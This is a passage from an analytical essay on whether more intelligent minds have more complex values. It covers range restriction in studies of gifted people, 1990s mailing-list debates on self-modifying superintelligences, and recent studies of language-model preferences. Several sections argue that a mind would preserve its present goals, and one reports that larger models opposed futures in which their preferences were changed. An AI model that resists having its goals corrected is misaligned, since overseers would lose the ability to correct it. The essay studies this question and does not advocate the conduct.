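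The observers may have contributed to this result. They judged complex women more harshly than complex men. The correlation between complexity and ratings of warmth was −0.43 among the women and −0.05 among the men. A second group of observers, who assessed the students as managers, thought the complex ones showed more initiative and were more objective about themselves.

Tetlock and colleagues also mention that before the American Civil War, simple thinkers were overrepresented among slavery's fiercest defenders and among its fiercest opponents, whom most of us would now admire. Complex thinkers were overrepresented among politicians in the middle, who looked for compromises that would avoid war and preserve the union but let slavery continue in many states. An abolitionist who refused to weigh slavery against anything had fewer trade-offs to explain. The case illustrates Sullivan's point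 that complex values need not be ethical.

Intelligence may still encourage some kinds of good behaviour. In *ethics vs intelligence*, a post to the Extropians' later mailing list, Sandberg (2012) wrote that smarter people tend to give more weight to the distant future because they can foresee consequences better. He said they are also better at cooperating in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which both players do better if neither betrays the other, though each is tempted to, because they can work out the value of cooperation. But cooperation chosen for this reason is an instrumental goal, and a swindler can work out its value too. Sandberg thought the human pattern was no guarantee that "super-smart systems will be nice", and Bostrom had made a similar point in 1998 about very intelligent people who are wicked.

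### Why samples of gifted people can mislead

Even if intelligence did make people's values more complex, researchers who studied only gifted people might find almost no relationship between the two, because gifted people differ relatively little from one another in intelligence. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, which means that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Assume that IQ has a correlation of 0.30 with some measure of complex values. Then a person who is 15 points cleverer can be expected to have values that are 0.30 standard deviations more complex. Now take a group in which IQ has a standard deviation of only 5 points. The relation between intelligence and values is the same as before, but a typical difference in IQ within this group is a third as large, so it produces a difference in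 complexity of only 0.10. Everything else that affects people's values, such as upbringing and temperament, varies as much as ever. The correlation within the group is

r = 0.10 ÷ √(0.10² + 1 − 0.30²) = 0.10 ÷ √0.92 ≈ 0.10

A researcher would need about 85 people from the general population to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the original correlation at the usual significance level. In the gifted group, she would need more than 700.

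A standard deviation of 5 is realistic for such groups. If IQ follows a bell curve, the top 1 percent starts at about 135, and the scores above that point have a standard deviation of a little under 5. About 86 percent of people in that group are within ten points of the cutoff.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, point out that the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, which ordinary tests don't show because gifted people get nearly everything right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoids this problem by giving college admission tests to children of about 12. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1 percent into quarters by score. Over 25 years later, the top quarter had achieved considerably more than the bottom quarter by measures such as doctorates, patents and publications. A large enough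 study with a difficult enough test can therefore detect effects of intelligence even among the gifted, but nobody has yet combined such a test with a good measure of how complex people's values are.

This makes the result from the business students look weaker. With 131 students, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.07 and 0.27. If the students' IQs had a standard deviation of 10, a correlation of 0.30 in the general population would shrink to about 0.21 among them, which is well inside that interval. So the relation may disappear above a certain level of intelligence, as Tetlock and colleagues suggested, or it may be steady but too weak to detect in this group.

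Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing slopes, or how much complexity increases with each additional IQ point. If the relation is steady, selecting people for high intelligence shrinks the correlation but doesn't change the slope. If the relation levels off, the slope should fall toward zero among the gifted.

They would also need a better measure. They could show people many pairs of outcomes that differ in features such as pain, choice and the presence of friends, ask which they prefer, and estimate how many interaction weights explain their answers. But careless answers add noise that hides interactions, so if intelligent people answer more carefully, their values will look more complex even if they are not.

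### From geniuses to Powers

If this test showed no relation in a large and varied sample, that would count against the premise that intelligence gave humans their wide range of values, because people in the sample would differ in intelligence while sharing much the same language, culture and dependence on others.

The result would tell us much less about Powers, because the differences among humans are so small compared with the gap between humans and Powers. That gap can't be measured in IQ points, because an IQ describes how a person ranks among other people. A score of 195 would already mean being about the cleverest person alive, so the scale has no score for a mind that outperforms everyone together.

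Suppose, though, that a better scale put a Power 100 standard deviations above the average person in intelligence, and that the correlation between intelligence and complexity of values was 0.05. A study of 1,000 people would probably miss a correlation that small, and researchers might reasonably report that geniuses are like everyone else. Yet if the relation continued in a straight line, the Power's values would be five standard deviations more complex than the average person's, a level that only about one person in 3.5 million reaches.

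The relationship between intelligence and the complexity of values need not be linear. Finding no increase in complexity among more intelligent humans would fit both Sullivan's plateau and Bostrom's view that intelligence only limits how complex values can be. It would also fit a sudden rise at higher intelligence, if a Power had concepts that no human has and came to care about what those concepts describe.

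A finding that highly intelligent people have more complex values would be just as hard to extend to a superintelligent Power, because geniuses share traits such as curiosity and affection with other people, and a Power might have neither.

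## Whether a mind gains or sheds values as it is improved

Dogs and geniuses did not choose what they care about, but a Power might be able to rewrite its own values. The complexity of those values would then depend partly on what the Power wanted them to be.

### Bostrom's autopotent minds

On 28 January 1997, in *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) used the word *autopotent* for a superintelligence with complete power over itself and complete self-knowledge. It might rewrite its own program or use a robot arm to rewire its hardware. By complete self-knowledge he meant a good general understanding of its own architecture, such as a superb future neuroscientist might have. He thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, either because people let them or through their own cunning.

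Suppose the makers of such a mind try to motivate it with pleasure, promising a reward for solving a hard physics problem. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, it can simply switch the pleasure on, at full strength and for as long as it likes. Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist". "Stable" is an odd word here, since a mind in permanent bliss might stay as it is for a very long time, though it wouldn't do any physics. Its one final goal would be the same as before, because physics was only ever a means to pleasure, even if its makers might think it had lost a value.

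Bostrom's remedy was to give the mind a goal outside itself. A mind that wants the problem solved gains nothing by making itself feel pleased or believe it has found the answer, because the problem would still be there. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, Hanson (1997) suggested that the system could instead want to do what people say and also want to keep wanting this, an idea that Marvin Minsky had pursued in a book.

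Bostrom agreed the next day and sorted values into kinds. A mind can value states of itself, such as pleasure, or states of the world. In either case, it can also care how the state came about. For example, it might value complexity in the world only if evolution produced it without human intervention.

Values about histories can be far more complex than values about states. A world with 1,024 possible states has 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion, possible three-step histories, and an agent could in principle rate each one separately. Most such values are much simpler, as when the only added condition is "without human intervention."

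Bostrom's original post ended with an argument about desires. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a *first-order desire*. A wish not to have that craving is a *second-order desire*, a desire about a desire. At present, smokers often give in to the craving despite that wish. Bostrom argued that once people have powerful ways to change what they want, their second-order desires will determine their first-order ones. Anyone trying to predict the distant future would then mainly need to know the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever had the most power when the technology arrived. In July 1997 Bostrom suggested that the people with the most power would be the influential members of the society that built the first superintelligence.

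Even if he was right, we can't tell whether values would become simpler or more complex without knowing the second-order desires. In *Emotion Selection*, a post from July 1999, a list member wanted to remove every trace of fear and anxiety but keep loneliness. Someone who did this would probably care about slightly fewer things. In March 1999, Bostrom wrote that he wanted everyone to have the chance to acquire "much richer emotional sensibilities", and a person who took that chance might come to care about many more things.

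Second-order desires can also conflict. A man might want to be calmer, and so to want fewer things, but also want to be someone who falls in love with everything he reads. An autopotent mind could rewrite these desires too. Bostrom mentioned that the relevant desires might be of an even higher order, but didn't say where the series would stop.

### Whether a mind needs goals at all

By February 1999 Bostrom was describing superintelligences that would pursue whatever goals people had given them. Yudkowsky replied on the 25th that goals are "entirely unnecessary" rather than arbitrary. He said he could write an AI with no initial goals whether or not morality was objective, so his argument did not depend on his earlier theory of the Meaning of Life. He thought a mind's choices follow from everything it knows and the rules of thumb it has learned, so they will change as it learns more, even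 if only slightly. He therefore called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera".

Yudkowsky pointed out that human emotions are more than a set of goals. When we get angry with someone, we acquire the subgoal of hitting him and also think worse of him.

Two days later Bostrom answered that goals are necessary by definition, because intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action, which requires a purpose. He did not think the same was true of emotions, and imagined a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still wants to defeat the enemy.

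If a goal is whatever an agent is trying to bring about, Bostrom was right, and even an AI that started without goals would have some as soon as it began to act intelligently. But a mind can have goals in this sense without storing them separately in a fixed form. Its goals could then drift as it learned, as Yudkowsky expected, so Bostrom could not show from this definition alone that they would stay the same.

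On 3 March Bostrom described an imaginary robot to clarify the idea of a fundamental value. The robot, RatioBot, lives on a computer screen. It has a long list that gives a number to each possible state of its world, and a module that simulates every sequence of ten moves and picks the one leading to the state with the highest number. If the robot can make four different moves at each step, it must check 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences. Looking twenty moves ahead would mean checking about 1.1 trillion. Bostrom therefore gave RatioBotII, a slightly smarter version, a planning module that looks further ahead and supplies suitable subgoals. RatioBotII has more goals than RatioBot, but all the new ones are instrumental, and the list is the same length.

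RatioBot is also a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, made the day before, that no element of a mind both stays the same and has the highest priority in choosing goals. However, RatioBot can't edit its list, and Yudkowsky was thinking of minds that could.

He also thought that people change their fundamental values all the time, for instance when they change religion. He wrote that his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom replied that the last of these had almost no content. He accepted that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but denied that people change them by rational choice. He thought that when two supposedly fundamental values conflict, a person has to replace them with a weighted sum of the two. Taken literally, this would make some people's values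 simpler, because a plain weighted sum can't include the judgement that pain matters less when somebody has chosen it, which needs an interaction weight.

In September Yudkowsky had a similar argument with a member who signed as den Otter. Yudkowsky still thought that any Power would find human emotions "fundamentally disposable". Den Otter replied that emotions give human life meaning, and that logic matters only as a tool for reaching emotional goals. He argued that nothing has value unless somebody appreciates it, so the sensible course was to stay alive and enjoy pleasant emotions until something better turned up. By his scoring, building a superintelligence might earn Yudkowsky 10 emotional points before it killed him, while uploading himself and living forever would earn infinitely many. Yudkowsky retorted that he gave the first option 20 points and the second 5.

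A mind that cared about nothing would seem to have no reason to improve itself, or to do anything else. But it doesn't follow that a Power would keep human emotions or care about many things. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 September, den Otter himself expected a superintelligence to modify its emotions, perhaps dropping some and adding others. He thought it would have to keep self-preservation, because a mind has to be alive to do things. Yudkowsky pointed out that survival could be merely a means to another goal. A machine might have the goal "Survive long enough to upload den Otter, then commit suicide."

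### Why a mind might keep the goals it has

In the same message, Yudkowsky asked den Otter to imagine Yudkowsky taking over his brain and using "dark neurosurgeries" to make him tremendously satisfied to be a slave. Presumably den Otter would refuse the operation, however much satisfaction it offered, because he would judge it by his existing desires. Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody has to value future satisfaction as such. His example also suggests why a mind that could change its final goals would usually keep them.

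Häggström's paperclip machine kept its goal for the same reason, because it judged every other goal by the paperclips it would lead to. In general, a mind whose values are given by a utility function U has a reason to replace it with another function V only if

E(U | adopt V) > E(U | keep U)

where E is the result the mind expects. Both sides measure success by U, the values it has now. Usually the right side is larger, because a later self that wants V will work for V. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom included the preservation of final goals among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals would share.

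The argument applies to both simple and complex values. A mind with a hundred goals expects to lose something it wants if it drops one of them. So if the argument is right, a mind in control of its own values will keep them about as complex as they already are.

There are exceptions. A mind whose rivals can read its goals may do better by adopting goals that they trust. A mind may also do better by discarding part of its values if that part takes up a lot of memory and almost never affects a decision. This second exception slightly favours simplicity, but a superintelligence with plenty of memory would seldom need to save space in this way.

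The argument also barely covers the period before a mind controls itself. On 28 February 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that arbitrary built-in goals would not last into the superhuman stage, because the AIs would "keep changing on you" and people would keep shutting them down. Bostrom conceded that an AI at about the human level might find its values in conflict unless they were very clear. A mind's values could therefore change a great deal while people were still improving it, then stay fixed once it could protect them, and their complexity at that point might be partly accidental.

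### Values that still matter at very large scale

A mind with complex values might still make a very simple world. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, an essay on the forum Less Wrong, describes an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one more. Above everything else, he wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. As long as he can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. But if a superintelligence inherited his values, it would turn nearly everything into orgasmium, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

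According to the essay, humans may resemble the alien more than we think, because most of our values are easy to satisfy for anyone with the resources of a galaxy. Suppose an agent has nine goals, each of which takes 1 unit of resources to satisfy and then yields 10 units of value. A tenth goal yields 1 unit of value for each unit of resources, without limit. An agent with only 9 units of resources ignores the tenth goal, but one with a million uses 999,991 of them on it, and an observer might well think the tenth goal was all it wanted.

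An agent with only the tenth goal would produce a total value of 1,000,000 by this measure. An agent with all ten would produce 1,000,081, less than a hundredth of a percent more. The essay therefore suggests that people might get almost everything they want from a superintelligence with only the few values that scale. These might be simple enough to write down by hand.

The calculation works only if values can be added together, as the essay acknowledges. Suppose the tenth goal is the number of happy lives, but a life without friendship is worth nothing. Then anyone who left out friendship would lose the whole million. Human values seem to interact this way quite often, so the shortcut looks dangerous. The essay also expresses uncertainty about which human values scale, or whether only a few do.

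The arguments made so far lead to different predictions about a mind's final goals as people, or the mind itself, improve it:

| Argument | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Second-order desires fix the others (Bostrom) | More or fewer, depending on those desires |
| Goals are unnecessary (Yudkowsky) | No fixed goals to count |
| Emotions give life meaning (den Otter) | Perhaps some losses and some additions |
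| A mind protects its present goals | About the same |
| Only a few values scale | The same, but with only a few visible in the outcome |

None of them gives a general reason to expect more final goals, and the extrapolation from animals requires one. The mind most likely to gain values is probably one that already wants richer values and can give them to itself.

### What language models prefer

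The posts of the 1990s were about minds that nobody had built. Researchers can now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots, about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of these models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 percent fall in global poverty. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times. They also reversed the order of the options, because some models answer "A" whenever they have no clear preference.

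They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more *coherent* the preferences are.

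Coherence rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random between each pair, 25 percent would be cyclic.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, agreement could increase as models get better at learning that text, even without moral convergence.

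In another experiment, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to these futures when the flip affected a strong preference. We would expect this if they preferred to preserve their goals, though the researchers note that it doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes. The researchers also changed the preferences of one small model, which was certainly not autopotent, by training it to agree with a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

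A result from Mazeika and colleagues bears on the argument about scale. When they varied the amount N of some good, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the utilities often closely fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b. On such a curve, going from 10 to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. If all of an agent's values had this shape and added up, it would divide its resources among them in proportion to their coefficients a, however rich it became, so no single value would crowd out the others. But the curves describe answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers left out goods for which the fit was poor.

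### Later tests

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. Then they counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. These are the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

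| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The models did better when they had time to reason, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the rate of cycles in the earlier study, but they cast doubt on the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

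Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven models ranked outcomes coherently, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Entries written for outcomes the model ranked high beat entries for those it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Entries written after the models were explicitly urged to perform well won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could recognize the improvement.

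A person can sincerely prefer one charity to another without translating any better for the one they prefer. But if these rankings described the models' final goals, we might expect them to affect what the models do, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the rankings affected the quality of this work.

The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them among long software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which people use a model reshapes its preferences, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which apparent consistency depended strongly on how researchers asked.

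Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' judgments were consistent in the amounts of money they assigned, as well as in the order of preferences. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate her for exchanging the lamp for the clock. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. But they asked the models to judge a person's preferences, so the inconsistency may lie in the models' picture of that person.

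### Coherence and complexity

A perfectly coherent model could have either simple or complex values. A strict hedonist and an agent with 1,023 interaction weights both have preferences without cycles.

For example, any ranking of 500 outcomes, however strange, is free of cycles. A one-line program could produce an alphabetical ranking, but an arbitrary ranking takes about 3,770 bits (roughly 470 bytes) to write down. Incoherent choices can take even more. Recording a separate coin toss for each of the 124,750 pairs of outcomes would take 124,750 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. So as a model's choices become more coherent, the maximum length of their description falls. This doesn't mean that larger models have simpler values, because coin tosses aren't values, but it does prevent us from inferring more complex values from greater coherence.

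The fitted utilities don't measure complexity either. Mazeika and colleagues assign a mean and a variance to each of the 500 outcomes, so they describe every language model with 1,000 numbers, however complex its values are. Researchers could instead count interaction weights in small and large models, using the same kind of test that would suit gifted people.

They would also have to separate final goals from instrumental ones, and *Utility Engineering* takes a first step toward this. In 20 short scenarios, each of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely the value it placed on a starting situation matched the value it placed on the likely endings. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Larger models thus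 seem to prefer some outcomes as means to others, so they may have considerably fewer final goals than the 500 outcomes they can rank.
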